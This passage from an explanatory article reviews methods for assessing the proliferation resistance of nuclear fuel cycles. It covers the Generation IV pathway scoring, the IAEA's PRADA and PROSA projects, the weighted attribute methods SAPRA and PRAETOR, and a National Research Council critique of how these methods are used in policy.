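The working group tested the method in a full-system case study of an imaginary site with four medium-sized sodium-cooled fast reactors, a dry store for fuel and a plant for recycling spent fuel (Boyer, Erpenbeck and Scherer, 2012). Nobody had designed such a site in full, so the group had to assume many of its details, including an inspection scheme with ten accounting areas and twenty-seven measurement points.

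The Generation IV International Forum's *Overview of PR&PP Case Study for the Example Sodium Cooled Fast Reactor* (2011) summarises the work, done mainly in 2007 and 2008. (PR&PP stands for proliferation resistance and physical protection.) The host state in the study had the capabilities of a typical developed industrial country and wanted enough plutonium for at least one weapon. The thieves were a trained group of twelve outsiders with one insider. Four subgroups of the study team each analysed one threat, and their enumerations differed considerably.

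| Threat | Targets | What the subgroup analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed diversion | 5 selected | 10 pathways, with a rough estimate for each as a whole |
| Concealed misuse | 6 identified | 1 pathway in eleven segments, for two versions of the reactor design |
| Breakout | 5 selected | The time needed for each target under different breakout strategies |
| Theft | 9 kinds of material listed | 1 pathway in detail, ending at the site boundary |

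The counts are weak evidence of which threat is more serious. The diversion subgroup produced ten times as many pathways as the misuse subgroup because it surveyed pathways broadly and in rough outline, while the misuse subgroup examined a single pathway in detail. None of the subgroups considered how a state would fabricate a weapon. The subgroups covered only selected examples from a larger list of possibilities, which was enough for a demonstration but would be a weak basis for calling the site resistant.

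The breakout subgroup concluded that breakout is better understood as a variation on diversion and misuse than as a separate threat. A state might abandon its commitments at once, wait until inspectors detect something, or follow a timetable set in advance. This choice affects how much time the state has and how complicated its work becomes. The group also confirmed, from its experience with misuse, that analysts have to look at combinations of equipment and processes, because no single action on one machine would be enough.

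The theft analysis showed that possible targets for theft and sabotage were close together, so guards might be unable to tell early enough which one the intruders intended. This would have been hard to learn from a list of targets alone. Guards can prevent theft by stopping intruders from leaving with the material, but to prevent sabotage they have to keep intruders from reaching the equipment at all. The group concluded that the site would probably need protection designed for sabotage, the more demanding case, including good detection at its perimeter.

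The study was less successful at separating one design from another. The working group considered a reference version of the reactor and three variations with different fuel. The diversion subgroup reviewed the variations and judged that they would make little difference. The misuse subgroup analysed its pathway for two of the versions and gave both the same overall ratings. The designs may have been about equally resistant to those threats, or the analysis may have been too coarse to detect a difference.

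The participants thought that a qualitative analysis was worthwhile even at a preliminary stage of design. They also found that it required considerable expertise in the design, international safeguards and physical protection. They repeatedly had to make assumptions about features that did not exist yet. The Forum gives the example of how long a door would delay an intruder. If analysts record such an assumption, it can become a requirement for the door's designer. If the designer can't meet it, the analysts have to revise the evaluation.

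Their other main lesson was that the method and its use needed more standardisation, as the differences between the four subgroups' outputs illustrate. In response, Revision 6 of the method added step-by-step guidance for users, but they can still choose their tools and which pathways to study in detail.

Timing is also a problem, because analysts have the most influence on a design early, when their list of pathways is roughest. *The GIF Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Methodology* (2018) describes a later exercise in which the working group and the designers of six reactor types assessed those designs together. When they published their results in 2011, the designs had only enough detail for a high-level evaluation but were still easy to change. As the designs matured, there were fewer opportunities to change them but more information about what inspectors would need.

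### PRADA and PROSA

The method developed by the IAEA's INPRO project already required nuclear systems to have multiple barriers to proliferation, but assessors needed a way to judge whether the barriers were good enough. A project called Proliferation Resistance: Acquisition/Diversion Pathway Analysis (PRADA) began work on this in 2008. South Korea led it, with participation from Canada, China, the United States and the European Commission.

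The PRADA team used as its test case a Korean process that turns spent fuel from a pressurised-water reactor into new fuel for a CANDU reactor, a heavy-water design. The team identified some high-level pathways through this fuel cycle and then examined one diversion pathway in more detail. The IAEA makes clear that the study was a test of the assessment method and did not evaluate the process comprehensively.

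PRADA's most useful conclusion was that analysts should judge robustness by how the barriers work together, and by whether inspectors could meet their goals and with what confidence. Counting barriers does not measure robustness, and assessing each one separately is not enough, because several barriers that can be defeated in the same way are little better than one. Robustness also depends on the state, since a technical barrier that would delay one country for years may barely slow another.

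The PRADA team recommended doing the assessment at three levels: the state, the whole nuclear energy system, and the individual facility with its specific pathways. Different barriers matter at each level. For example, an export agreement may apply to a whole country, while a camera covers one room. This approach partly connects INPRO's list of requirements with the Generation IV method's pathways, and the team proposed that the two groups develop a coordinated set of tools.

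The follow-on project, Proliferation Resistance and Safeguardability Assessment Tools (PROSA), began in 2012. According to the IAEA, its participants wanted an assessment that was simpler and easier to understand. They reduced INPRO's five requirements for proliferation resistance to three, which concern the state's commitments, the detectability of diversion or misuse, and multiple barriers. They also allowed a country that buys a proven type of reactor to do a simplified assessment, while one that develops new technology must do a more extensive one. Their demonstration of the approach, on the conceptual design of a Korean plant for making fast-reactor fuel, included a coarse analysis of diversion paths.

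PRADA was mainly an attempt to work out how to analyse pathways and barriers. PROSA simplified that analysis and fitted it into a procedure that governments could use routinely. The simpler procedure should be easier to repeat in many countries, but a country that relies on proven technology and a short list of requirements may have less reason to look for an unfamiliar pathway.

PROSA also changed who does the assessing. It is designed for national teams that want to show other countries, without making expensive changes to their plants, that their nuclear energy is peaceful. Under the Como definition, however, the host state is the adversary, so a PROSA team examines barriers against its own government. Such a team has excellent access to the declared facilities but little reason to speculate about secret ones. The IAEA says that national assessors are concerned primarily with the systems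 under their own state's control, while outside parties, such as equipment suppliers and other states' export authorities, also want assurance that no undeclared material or facilities exist.

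## How pathways are scored

After analysts have constructed a pathway, they estimate how hard it would be for the adversary to complete. The Generation IV method uses six measures for this. Analysts estimate each measure on a scale called a metric, such as months for time. They then sort each estimate into one of five bins, labelled from "very low" to "very high" resistance, so that they can compare months, dollars and probabilities. They report the six labels for each pathway separately. Several other methods combine their scores into a single number, which is easier to use but can rank two systems in the wrong order.

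### The six measures

The Generation IV International Forum publishes example metrics and bins as a starting point, but analysts may choose others that suit the threat.

| Measure | Example metric | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Probability that the state fails for technical reasons | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–95% | 95–100% |
| Cost | Annual cost as a share of the state's military budget | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–100% | Over 100% |
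| Time | Time from the first action to completion | 0–3 months | 3 months–1 year | 1–10 years | 10–30 years | Over 30 years |
| Fissile material type | Ranked categories | Highly enriched uranium | Weapons-grade plutonium | Reactor-grade plutonium | Deep-burn plutonium | Low-enriched uranium |
| Detection probability | Probability that international safeguards detect the action | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–95% | 95–100% |
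| Detection resource efficiency | Gigawatt-years of electricity per person-day of inspection | Under 0.01 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.04–0.1 | 0.1–0.3 | Over 0.3 |

A higher label always means more resistance, so highly enriched uranium, the material a state would most like to have, is rated "very low". The first four measures depend mainly on intrinsic features, and the last two also depend on international safeguards. The Forum warns that the labels are for comparing pathways, not for judging how resistant a technology is.

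Technical difficulty covers everything that could make the state's engineers fail: radiation, the danger of an accidental chain reaction, missing design information, and parts that the state can neither buy nor make. The estimate is a subjective probability that depends on the state. A country that already runs a commercial enrichment plant would find it easier to build a hidden one, though it might still struggle to make some export-controlled components. Difficulty also falls over time as the state's engineers learn, so each estimate applies only to a particular date. The Forum made the two extreme bins narrow to make them stringent. The middle bin is the widest because it will usually contain the most uncertain estimates.

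The cost score also depends on the state's military budget. The Forum suggests using roughly $2 billion a year for a country that has only reactors and $20 billion for one with a full fuel cycle. A pathway that costs $2.4 billion over three years, or $0.8 billion a year, would take 40 per cent of the smaller budget ("medium") but 4 per cent of the larger one ("very low"). If the poorer state spreads the same spending over six years, the annual share falls to 20 per cent and the cost label drops to "low". The time label stays at "medium" because three years and six years are in the same bin. A state can therefore make a pathway look less resistant on cost by spending more slowly, without making it look more resistant on time.

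Time normally runs from the state's first action to divert material or misuse a plant until the material is ready for a weapon, and does not include making the weapon. The estimate depends heavily on what analysts assume the state has already done. The Forum estimates that extracting plutonium might take three to twelve months, but only if the extraction plant already exists. Breakout makes time harder to estimate because the state may change its process to save time or switch to a target it can reach sooner, and it may do either in a hurry if inspectors have just caught it.

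Fissile materials are ranked by how much a state would prefer them, not by whether they are usable. Deep-burn plutonium, for example, has been through reactors repeatedly and contains more of the isotopes that weapon designers do not want, but a state could still use it in a weapon. A detailed basis for ranking the different kinds of plutonium is classified, which is one reason the published categories are so broad. Specialists were still debating these categories when the Forum published Revision 6.

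This measure also overlaps with the others. A state that wants a reliable weapon from reactor-grade plutonium needs more time, money and skill than one that starts with better material, so the same disadvantage affects four measures. A state that would settle for a crude device avoids much of the extra work. Adding up the six labels would count the poor material several times.

Detection probability is cumulative, so analysts have to state the period it covers and keep that period consistent with their time estimate. Inspectors may miss a diversion because their instruments are imprecise, because an anomaly has an innocent explanation, such as a seal that an operator broke by mistake, or because the plant differs from its drawings. If a state might use a particular trick to hide its activity, the Forum wants analysts to treat the trick as part of a separate pathway rather than lower the probability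 by an arbitrary amount. For hidden facilities, the estimate may be so uncertain that a description of how somebody might find them is more useful than a number.

The last measure, detection resource efficiency, matters more to the IAEA than to the adversary, because it measures how much energy production the agency's inspectors can cover, in gigawatt-years per person-day of inspection. A reactor that supplies one gigawatt for a year and needs twenty person-days of inspection scores 0.05, which is "medium". With five person-days it would score 0.2, which is "high". The Forum acknowledges several problems with this metric. It treats every gigawatt-year as needing a similar amount of inspection, and it gives too high a score to a reactor whose fuel comes from a plant outside the assessment. It can also lower a design's score because of a feature that makes the design resistant. For example,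 the fuel in a pebble-bed reactor consists of a very large number of small balls, which are a burden for inspectors to count, but a state would have to remove a great many of them to obtain enough material.

### From segments to a whole pathway

Analysts estimate five of the six measures for each segment and then combine the results. For technical difficulty, the state completes the pathway only if it succeeds at every segment, so the chances of success multiply. If the segments are independent of each other, the probability that the pathway fails is:

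P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability of failure in the first segment, and so on. Take a pathway with three independent segments whose failure probabilities are 10%, 50% and 10%:

1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.595, or 59.5%

On the example scale, the three segments are rated "low", "medium" and "low", and the pathway is rated "medium". Most of the pathway's difficulty comes from the middle segment. If the state could skip that segment by buying what it needed, the probability of failure over the other two would be 19 per cent, and the pathway's rating would drop to "low".

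The figure of 59.5 per cent is less precise than it looks, because its three inputs are the medians that the Forum gives for wide bins. A "low" segment could have a failure probability from 5 to 25 per cent, and a "medium" one from 25 to 75 per cent. The pathway's failure probability is 32 per cent with the lowest values in each bin and 86 per cent with the highest, so the same three labels could give a pathway rated "medium" or "high".

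Small probabilities of failure also accumulate. Three segments that each have a 10 per cent chance of failure are all rated "low", but the chance that at least one fails is 27.1 per cent, which is just inside "medium". This is reasonable if the state has to overcome three separate difficulties. But it means analysts can raise a pathway's score by splitting a segment in two and giving each half the rating they gave the whole. When they refine a pathway, they have to divide the original difficulty among the new segments rather than copy it.

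The figure of 59.5 per cent in the first example also assumes that the segments fail independently. Suppose that the state's main weakness is a shortage of good chemists, and that all three segments need them. The failures would then tend to occur together. At the extreme, the state would fail at an easier segment only if it also failed at the hard one, and the pathway's failure probability would be 50 per cent. If the failures never occurred together, it would be 70 per cent. The "medium" bin is wide enough to include all three figures, so wrongly assuming independence would not change the score in this example.

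Analysts use the same formula to calculate the overall probability of detection, replacing each segment's probability of failure with its probability of detection. Three segments with detection probabilities of 10, 50 and 10 per cent give a 59.5 per cent chance that inspectors notice at least one of them. The assumption of independence is riskier here, because a state that falsified one set of records might defeat all three checks. The Forum also asks analysts to consider how long the state spends on each segment, because inspectors have more opportunities to notice an activity that lasts for years.

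The other measures have simpler rules. Analysts add up the costs of all the segments, and one expensive segment often accounts for most of the total. They measure inspection effort by adding up the resources needed for each segment, but they count an instrument only once if it covers several segments.

Times add up only when the state has to finish one job before it starts the next. Suppose diverting the material takes 8 months, building a hidden processing plant 24 months, and processing 6 months. A state that diverts the material while it builds the plant needs 24 + 6 = 30 months, not 38. Both totals are rated "medium", but other governments would have eight months less to respond.

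Material type is the exception, because analysts judge it only for the whole pathway, based on the material that emerges at the end of processing. If a state diverts low-enriched uranium and enriches it further in a hidden plant, it ends up with highly enriched uranium, so the pathway is rated "very low" for material type rather than "very high". The low enrichment of the original fuel still provides some protection, but analysts count it in the difficulty, cost and time of the enrichment. The Forum suggests also reporting the material at intermediate stages, since designers may want to know what leaves their own plant.

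### Comparing pathways without a total

The Forum includes a made-up comparison of four pathways to demonstrate how analysts might present their results. Some entries are ranges, to reflect uncertainty.

| Measure | Pathway 1 | Pathway 2 | Pathway 3 | Pathway 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Low | Low | Very low | Very low |
| Cost | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |
| Time | Very low | Low | High to very high | Low to medium |
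| Fissile material type | Very low | Very low | Medium | Medium to high |
| Detection probability | Very low | Very low to low | Medium to high | High to very high |
| Detection resource efficiency | Low | Low | Low to high | Medium to high |

The ranking of pathways 3 and 4 depends on the measure. Pathway 3 would take at least ten years, while pathway 4 might take less than one. But a state that followed pathway 4 would be more likely to be caught, and might end up with less desirable material. Engineering alone can't determine which pathway is the weaker point in the system, because that also depends on the state's priorities. A government that expected a war soon might choose pathway 4, and one that feared sanctions might choose pathway 3.

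Pathway 1 is at least as attractive to the state as pathway 2 on every measure, and it is faster, so the state has no reason to prefer pathway 2. The Forum calls the pathways that remain after such comparisons the efficient frontier. Analysts cannot rank these pathways without deciding how to weigh the measures against each other. Here the frontier consists of pathways 1, 3 and 4.

Analysts could produce a single ranking of the pathways by giving each measure a weight, but the Forum rejects this. The weights would have to represent the state's preferences, and analysts don't normally know how strongly a state wants to avoid detection or how much delay it would accept to avoid it. They can use these preferences if the threat definition specifies them. Otherwise, they compare the pathways in pairs or groups.

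This caution also keeps pathways on the frontier that a state is unlikely to choose. Pathways 3 and 4 are there only because their technical difficulty is "very low" instead of "low". On every other measure, pathway 1 is as good for the state or better. Pathway 3 takes ten years or more and pathway 1 takes less than three months, so a state would have to care a great deal about a small reduction in the risk of technical failure to choose pathway 3. Most analysts would probably ignore pathway 3 and concentrate on pathway 1, but comparing the labels gives them no formal reason to do so.

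An assessment that uses no weights may also leave a government's question unanswered. The National Research Council describes how the United States used the Generation IV method to compare future fuel cycles for its Global Nuclear Energy Partnership programme. Some options used the fuel once, and others recycled some or all of its long-lived heavy elements. The assessment listed the strengths and weaknesses of each but named no preferred option, on the grounds that their risks and benefits were complementary. That may well have been correct, but the Department of Energy still had to choose, and a draft environmental report it prepared in parallel stated a preference for recycling.

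The Generation IV International Forum is more willing to combine measures for physical protection. Its three measures are the probability that attackers succeed, the consequences if they do, and the resources the operator spends on protection. Analysts multiply the first two to get the risk of a pathway, then assess how far spending on protection would reduce it. They don't have to guess how a thief weighs speed against secrecy, but they still have to express the consequences on a common scale. The same approach is already used to protect other important infrastructure, so a government can compare a reactor with a dam and spend where the risk is greatest.

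### Methods that weight and add

*Assessing the Proliferation Resistance of Innovative Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (Bari, Roglans and colleagues, 2003) divides the integrated methods into two families. In scenario analysis, which includes pathway methods, analysts model what the proliferator does and estimate how likely it is to succeed. In attribute analysis, they list the features of a system that affect proliferation, such as the bulk of its material, and weight them by judgment. Bari later helped lead the Generation IV working group, which chose scenario analysis.

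Much of the second family builds on the work of TOPS, the American task force that reported in 2001. Its members decided at their first meeting, in November 1999, that they needed metrics for proliferation resistance. They ran short of time and found quantifiable metrics difficult to develop, so they settled for a list of qualitative attributes. Analysts identify the threats at each point in a fuel cycle, from mining to disposal, and judge how effective the barriers are, using an ordinary light-water reactor with once-through fuel as the baseline.

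TOPS could compare two systems only one attribute at a time and did not combine the attributes into an overall score. In an annex on the attributes, NERAC warned that the framework "cannot be used to quantitatively score or rank technologies" and noted that it had no system for estimating weights. Other analysts later built on the list and added weights.

The National Research Council adapted a notional scoring table from a 2004 study. The table has a row for each of fifteen steps in a fuel cycle, from enrichment to waste disposal, and a column for each of ten barriers. Every cell contains "low", "medium" or "high", and every column has a weight. For example, the technical capability that a proliferator needs has a weight of 0.8 and the isotopic barrier has a weight of 0.2, so the first counts four times as much as the second. An analyst can use the weights to combine all 150 entries into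 one value for the fuel cycle. The entries in this example are random because it is only meant to show the format. In a real assessment, specialists would supply them.

A French working group drawn from government ministries, the national safety institute and the nuclear industry developed the Simplified Approach for Proliferation Resistance Assessment (SAPRA). It divides proliferation into four stages: diverting the material, transporting it, transforming it into a usable form, and fabricating a weapon. *New Tool for Proliferation Resistance Evaluation* (Metcalf, 2009) reports that a panel of experts rates each barrier from 0, for no barrier, to 4, for an extremely resistant one. For each stage, the analysts add the ratings and rescale the total so that the maximum is 1. In the published study that Metcalf examined, the overall value was the average of the four stage values.

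Metcalf had several objections. Treating barriers equally is wrong if some matter more than others, and adding barriers to the list dilutes the influence of each. A 3 for the difficulty of handling material has no clear relationship to a 3 for the chance of detection. Another panel might give different ratings, a problem that affects expert judgment throughout this field. A simple average also ignores what the proliferator intends to do, so Metcalf thought that SAPRA measured a facility's vulnerability rather than the risk. But he considered the division into stages an improvement, because readers can see where the resistance comes from.

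### The Texas A&M utility method

Charlton, LeBouf and colleagues (2007) tried to make the scoring less dependent on panels. Their method applies multi-attribute utility analysis, a technique from decision theory for comparing options that differ in several respects. In its simplest form, the technique gives each option a score:

R = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Each w is a weight, and the weights sum to 1. Each u is a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that represents how much resistance an attribute provides. A utility function calculates it from the attribute's physical value. The attributes include the attractiveness level that the US Department of Energy assigns to a material, the proportion of certain plutonium isotopes, and the uncertainty of the measurements inspectors rely on.

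Charlton and his colleagues calculate a value for each step in a fuel cycle, then combine the steps into a "nuclear security measure" for the whole. According to the National Research Council, the method uses fourteen attributes, weighted with input from experts. The measure ranges from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (proliferation-proof). The method covers only diversion by the host state and assumes that the state's intention to proliferate is always at its maximum.

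Metcalf's own tool, called PRAETOR, was a later version from the same university. One of its utility functions illustrates how the conversion works. If N is the number of significant quantities of material at a facility, the utility is:

- 1 − N/50, when N is less than 20
- 0.6 × (1 − (N − 20)/180), when N is between 20 and 200
- 0, when N is more than 200

A small laboratory with five significant quantities scores 0.9, and a large reprocessing plant with 100 scores 0.33. Metcalf reasoned that it would be obvious if the whole stock disappeared from a facility with only one significant quantity, while a diversion from a plant that handles hundreds could more easily be hidden among measurement errors. This makes sense, and two analysts who enter the same number of significant quantities will get the same score. But the scores may not be accurate, because they still depend on Metcalf's judgment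 about the shape of the curve.

Metcalf's function for detection probability rises steeply in the middle because it assumes that a proliferating government will accept a 25 per cent risk of detection but not a 70 per cent risk. A detection probability of 25 per cent gives a resistance of about 0.1, and 70 per cent gives about 0.9. On the Generation IV example scale, both probabilities are "medium", with 25 per cent at the lower edge of the bin. The same improvement in inspection therefore raises Metcalf's score sharply but leaves the Generation IV rating unchanged.

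The weights are also contestable. An earlier version of the tool, by Metcalf's predecessor Giannangeli, weighted its attributes equally, so the noise from a processing plant counted as much as its radioactive releases. Metcalf instead based the weights on a survey of thirty-three people, some of them non-proliferation specialists and others from fields such as particle physics and industrial engineering. PRAETOR combines sixty-three attributes in three tiers, so a specialist can examine individual attributes while a policymaker can look only at the four stages of proliferation or at the final number.

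PRAETOR also multiplies where the simpler form adds. The standard multiplicative formula is:

1 + KR = (1 + Kw₁u₁)(1 + Kw₂u₂)…(1 + Kwₙuₙ)

K is a constant chosen so that R equals 1 when every utility is 1, and the weights no longer have to sum to 1. Their sum now affects how far one strong barrier can make up for a missing one. Suppose there are two equally weighted barriers, one perfect and one absent. If the weights sum to 1, the score is 0.5, as it would be with simple addition. If they sum to 1.5, the score is 0.75, and if they sum to 0.5, it is 0.25. Giannangeli had set the sum at 2.0 for mathematical simplicity. Metcalf objected that this choice unintentionally built in an assumption about the proliferator's attitude to risk, and he let the analyst choose the sum.

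Double counting can also distort the weights. Cleary, Rexroth and colleagues (2007), in *Strengthening the Foundations of Proliferation Assessment Tools*, warn that related inputs can give a feature more or less influence than anyone intended. For instance, if radiation makes spent fuel harder to handle, harder to transport and easier to detect, it may raise three scores and so be weighted three times. They recommend that users be able to trace how each input affects the result, and they thought that what analysts learn while applying a method matters more than any final number. The team included Charlton and two analysts from the French nuclear company AREVA, so some of those urging caution had worked with these scoring methods.

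### When an average misleads

Combining scores for attributes is a different problem from combining scores for the points an adversary could exploit. Suppose a state could divert material from three points in fuel cycle X, and analysts score their resistance at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for an average of 0.63. Fuel cycle Y also has three such points, and each scores 0.6. A ranking by averages puts X ahead of Y.

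The state needs only one of the three points, however, and it can choose which. In fuel cycle X it would choose the point that scores 0.1, while in Y the weakest point scores 0.6. By that standard, Y is much more resistant. The average can also rise without making it harder for the state to get material. If engineers made the two strong points in X perfect, its average would rise to 0.7, but the state would still take material from the third point.

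An average would be appropriate for an adversary who picked a diversion point at random, and it might be a fair approximation for an outsider who didn't know which point was weakest. It is least suitable for a host state, which owns the plant and can take its time studying all three points.

SAPRA's average has a different problem, because a state has to complete all four stages rather than choose among them. If the stages scored 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average would be only 0.3, even though the state would have to get past the stage that scored 0.9. If these scores were independent probabilities of failure, the attempt would fail about 93 per cent of the time. SAPRA's scores are not probabilities, so analysts can't simply use this calculation instead. But the average still underrates the resistance of a sequence with one strong stage, which is the opposite of its error for a set of alternatives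 with one weak member.

The Generation IV method avoids both errors by treating segments within a pathway differently from separate pathways. Within a pathway, analysts let the difficulty of successive segments accumulate. Between pathways, they look for the ones a state would be most likely to choose, and they never let a strong pathway compensate for a weak one. They can't always identify a single weakest pathway, because one pathway may be weaker than another on some of the six measures and stronger on others.

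A method that ends in one number can preserve some of this information too. Charlton and his colleagues calculate a value for every step before they combine the steps, so an analyst can report the lowest value next to the total. Readers may still look only at the total. At a workshop that the National Research Council recorded in 2011, Charlton said that a single figure is clearer for a decision-maker but loses information, and that a quantitative result can mislead because it hides subjective judgments. According to the later committee, officials at the US agency responsible for non-proliferation said they did not usually use such methods, partly because they were reluctant to rely on "a single rolled-up measure".

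### Which method suits which stage

Pathway analysis takes more work. Bari and colleagues expected an in-depth assessment to take about six months, and thought that less than a week was too short for any of the methods unless much information was already available. Policymakers can set deadlines of a single day. Pathway analysis also works best with a detailed design, which may not exist when a government is choosing between fuel cycles. Bari and colleagues therefore recommended attribute analysis for deciding which concepts deserve serious investment, and pathway analysis later, when engineers are designing a facility and can still correct its weaknesses.

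Bari and his colleagues wanted analysts to report the uncertainty along with the score, whichever method they used. Without it, a policymaker who sees a chart with a taller bar for fuel cycle A than for B will conclude that A is more resistant. If the uncertainty ranges overlap, the analysis supports at most the conclusion that A is probably more resistant.

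## Criticisms of proliferation-resistance assessment

In 2003 Bari and his colleagues asked analysts to report the uncertainty in their scores. Ten years later, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and technology, reviewed six methods and found that analysts rarely did so and that officials made little use of the results. Most of the committee's criticisms concern how analysts carry out assessments. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had made a more basic objection in 2009, arguing that proliferation is a political problem that better technology cannot solve.

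### The six methods under review

Two parts of the US Department of Energy asked for the review. The nuclear energy office wanted guidance on choosing future fuel cycles. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which handles non-proliferation, wanted a better way to describe the risks of nuclear power around the world.

The committee called the methods "predefined frameworks" because analysts score a fuel cycle against a list of attributes fixed in advance. It chose the TOPS attributes, France's SAPRA, the Texas A&M utility method, the Generation IV method and two others. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency had adapted the TOPS attributes to compare fast-reactor systems. It considered both secret diversion by a state and theft by a smaller group. Risk-Informed Proliferation Analysis (RIPA) uses diagrams of the steps towards a weapon to estimate the most likely routes and the cost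 and time of each. The committee found no example of anyone applying RIPA to a specific case.

It left out the IAEA's INPRO method as unfinished. According to INPRO's own 2008 guidance, its consultants had not agreed on scales for some indicators or on what result should count as acceptable.

### Expert judgment

All six methods depend on specialists' opinions, even for inputs that seem purely physical. For example, material is usually considered "self-protecting", meaning too dangerous for a thief to handle, if it gives off at least 100 rem per hour at one metre (a rem is a unit of radiation dose), but some experts think the threshold should be 500. Whether material that gives off 300 rem per hour counts as self-protecting therefore depends on which threshold is used, and a more accurate measurement would not settle it.

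Other fields have procedures for collecting this kind of opinion. Guidance that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1996 calls for three kinds of participant: specialists in parts of the subject, generalists who know all of it, and "normative experts" trained in probability and decision analysis. A discussion leader asks the experts to explain their estimates to each other. This shows whether they all understood the question the same way, and they can change their minds if someone raises a fact or an assumption they had missed.

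The committee found no explanation in any of the six methods of how analysts had selected their experts, and no mention of a normative expert or generalist. Only the documents for the Texas A&M and Generation IV methods explained how analysts had collected the experts' opinions, which was through questionnaires and surveys. Suppose one expert rates a step "low" for technical difficulty and another rates it "high". They may disagree about the chemistry, or the first may have assumed that the state already owns a reprocessing plant. A discussion would probably reveal the reason for the difference, but a survey records only the ratings.

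In Revision 6 of its method, published two years before the review, the Generation IV working group warned that informal elicitation often gives "demonstrably biased or otherwise flawed answers" and added advice on choosing experts and using a more formal process. The committee considered these changes insufficient, partly because analysts would still use a survey form.

This criticism of the procedures is well supported, but the committee did not show that better elicitation would have changed any particular ranking. Like officials, it also favoured assessments by specially assembled teams, without evaluating them in the same structured way. Those teams rely on expert opinion too, and they often work closely with intelligence agencies, so outsiders are even less able to check how they reached their conclusions.

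### Uncertainty and the appearance of objectivity

An uncertainty analysis estimates how uncertain the final result is, given the uncertainty in each input. A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to find which inputs affect the result most. The committee thought sensitivity analysis could be more important than the result itself, because a government can use it to identify which assumptions to check before relying on the result.

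The committee found little uncertainty or sensitivity analysis. The Texas A&M method allowed for errors in measuring nuclear material but for almost no other uncertainty. The French analysts left uncertainty out altogether. The Generation IV group acknowledged that its broad categories made the results uncertain and told users to deal with this, but gave them no way to do so. Only the French and Japanese analysts had reported any sensitivity analysis, and only for some attributes. According to the committee, users could in principle add quantitative analyses of both kinds to the Generation IV, Texas A&M and RIPA methods.

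Charlton had warned at the 2011 workshop that a number can hide the subjective judgments behind it, and these gaps make that problem worse. The National Research Council committee similarly warned about scores that look like the output of a simulation.

The criticism applies most to methods that produce a total. The Generation IV method keeps its six measures separate, so a reader can see which one makes a pathway look strong. The committee acknowledged that none of the six methods has to produce a single number. But the label for each measure still comes from expert judgment, so keeping the measures separate solves only part of the problem.

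### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

A plant's proliferation resistance may depend on details that nobody knew when analysts assessed it decades before construction. The committee's examples include the route of the pipes between sensitive processes and the distance that material must travel without adequate monitoring. The committee therefore wrote that assessments have a "shelf life" and that analysts should update them as the design develops.

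Nuclear safety provides some evidence of how much such details matter. Every US nuclear power plant has had a probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers ask what could go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. The National Research Council committee reported that the results can differ significantly between two units of the same type built side by side. If accident risk results can differ this much between finished plants, an assessment of an unbuilt design is unlikely to hold for every plant that uses it.

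Some inputs stay valid much longer. A radioactive isotope will decay at the same rate in thirty years, and the committee regarded such physical properties as robust. Analysts can also wait for more information, though by then the design is harder to change. *Systematic proliferation resistance analysis of Small Modular Reactor designs* applies the Generation IV method only to small reactors with a detailed design, so that enough information relevant to inspection is available.

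### How rarely officials used the results

The committee asked both sponsors and many of the officials who briefed it for cases in which one of the frameworks had informed a decision. It received two, both involving the Generation IV method. NNSA officials were most reluctant to use the frameworks for decisions about a particular country. They disliked single scores and worried that a framework would determine the decision or "box the decision maker in". They also worried that people would read "proliferation resistance" as "proliferation-proof".

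Officials preferred case-by-case assessments, in which a team of specialists studies one technology in one country or region. They also used short checklists. The NNSA's export control office, for instance, answers the same seven questions in every export review. According to the committee, officials had also noticed that the frameworks revealed no proliferation problems they didn't already know about. The TOPS task force had said much the same about its own first attempt in 2001.

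The committee inferred how useful the methods were from how often officials used them. This is reasonable but imperfect, because officials might ignore a good method that is unfamiliar or inconvenient. But the State Department used a similar tool to help decide which countries to work with on nuclear, chemical and biological security, and the Department of Homeland Security used another to plan systems for detecting nuclear material. In both cases, the officials concerned took part in the analysis and did not treat the output as binding. This suggests that involving officials may increase a method's influence more than improving its scoring would.

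#### The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership

The first of the two cases, a comparison of fuel cycles for the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, ended without a preferred option. The Department of Energy was drafting its environmental report at the same time, so it could state a preference for recycling in the report without waiting for the assessment. Officials did not cite the assessment directly, so the committee could not tell whether or how it had affected any decision.

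The case is therefore weak evidence that the method is useful, though it does not show that the analysis was wrong. If nobody weighs the strengths against the weaknesses, officials can choose on other grounds and still truthfully say they considered proliferation.

#### South Korean pyroprocessing

Pyroprocessing dissolves spent fuel in molten salt and uses an electric current to separate out material for new fuel. South Korea wanted US consent to use it on spent fuel that originally came from the United States. When South Korea first considered the technique, the US government decided that it was not reprocessing and was acceptable. After engineers had developed it further, analysts used the Generation IV method to compare it with PUREX, the conventional process, which separates pure plutonium. They found a negligible difference in proliferation resistance between the two when they compared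 both with using fuel only once.

The US government used this study to help justify changing its policy. South Korea disputed the change, and the two countries began a joint ten-year study of spent fuel that would also cover the proliferation resistance of pyroprocessing.

This case is the best evidence that a framework can do more than confirm what officials already believe. However, the committee's account does not establish whether the study changed anyone's mind or gave officials a reason for a decision they already favoured. The dispute also shows that a shared method may not produce agreement. South Korea belongs to the working group that maintains the Generation IV method, yet the two governments disagreed about the conclusion.

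The committee drew a narrower lesson, that analysts should repeat an assessment as a technology develops. It returned to pyroprocessing when discussing a simpler approach planned by the Department of Energy, which would rate fuel cycles by the types and quantities of material they produce. A fuel cycle may contain only unattractive material but include equipment that could turn it into more attractive material. A rating based on the material alone would miss this, as had happened with pyroprocessing.

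### An adversary that adapts

Analysts cannot assess proliferation in the way that engineers assess reactor accidents, partly because a government, unlike an accident, can respond to precautions. It can look at the inspectors' arrangements and choose another route.

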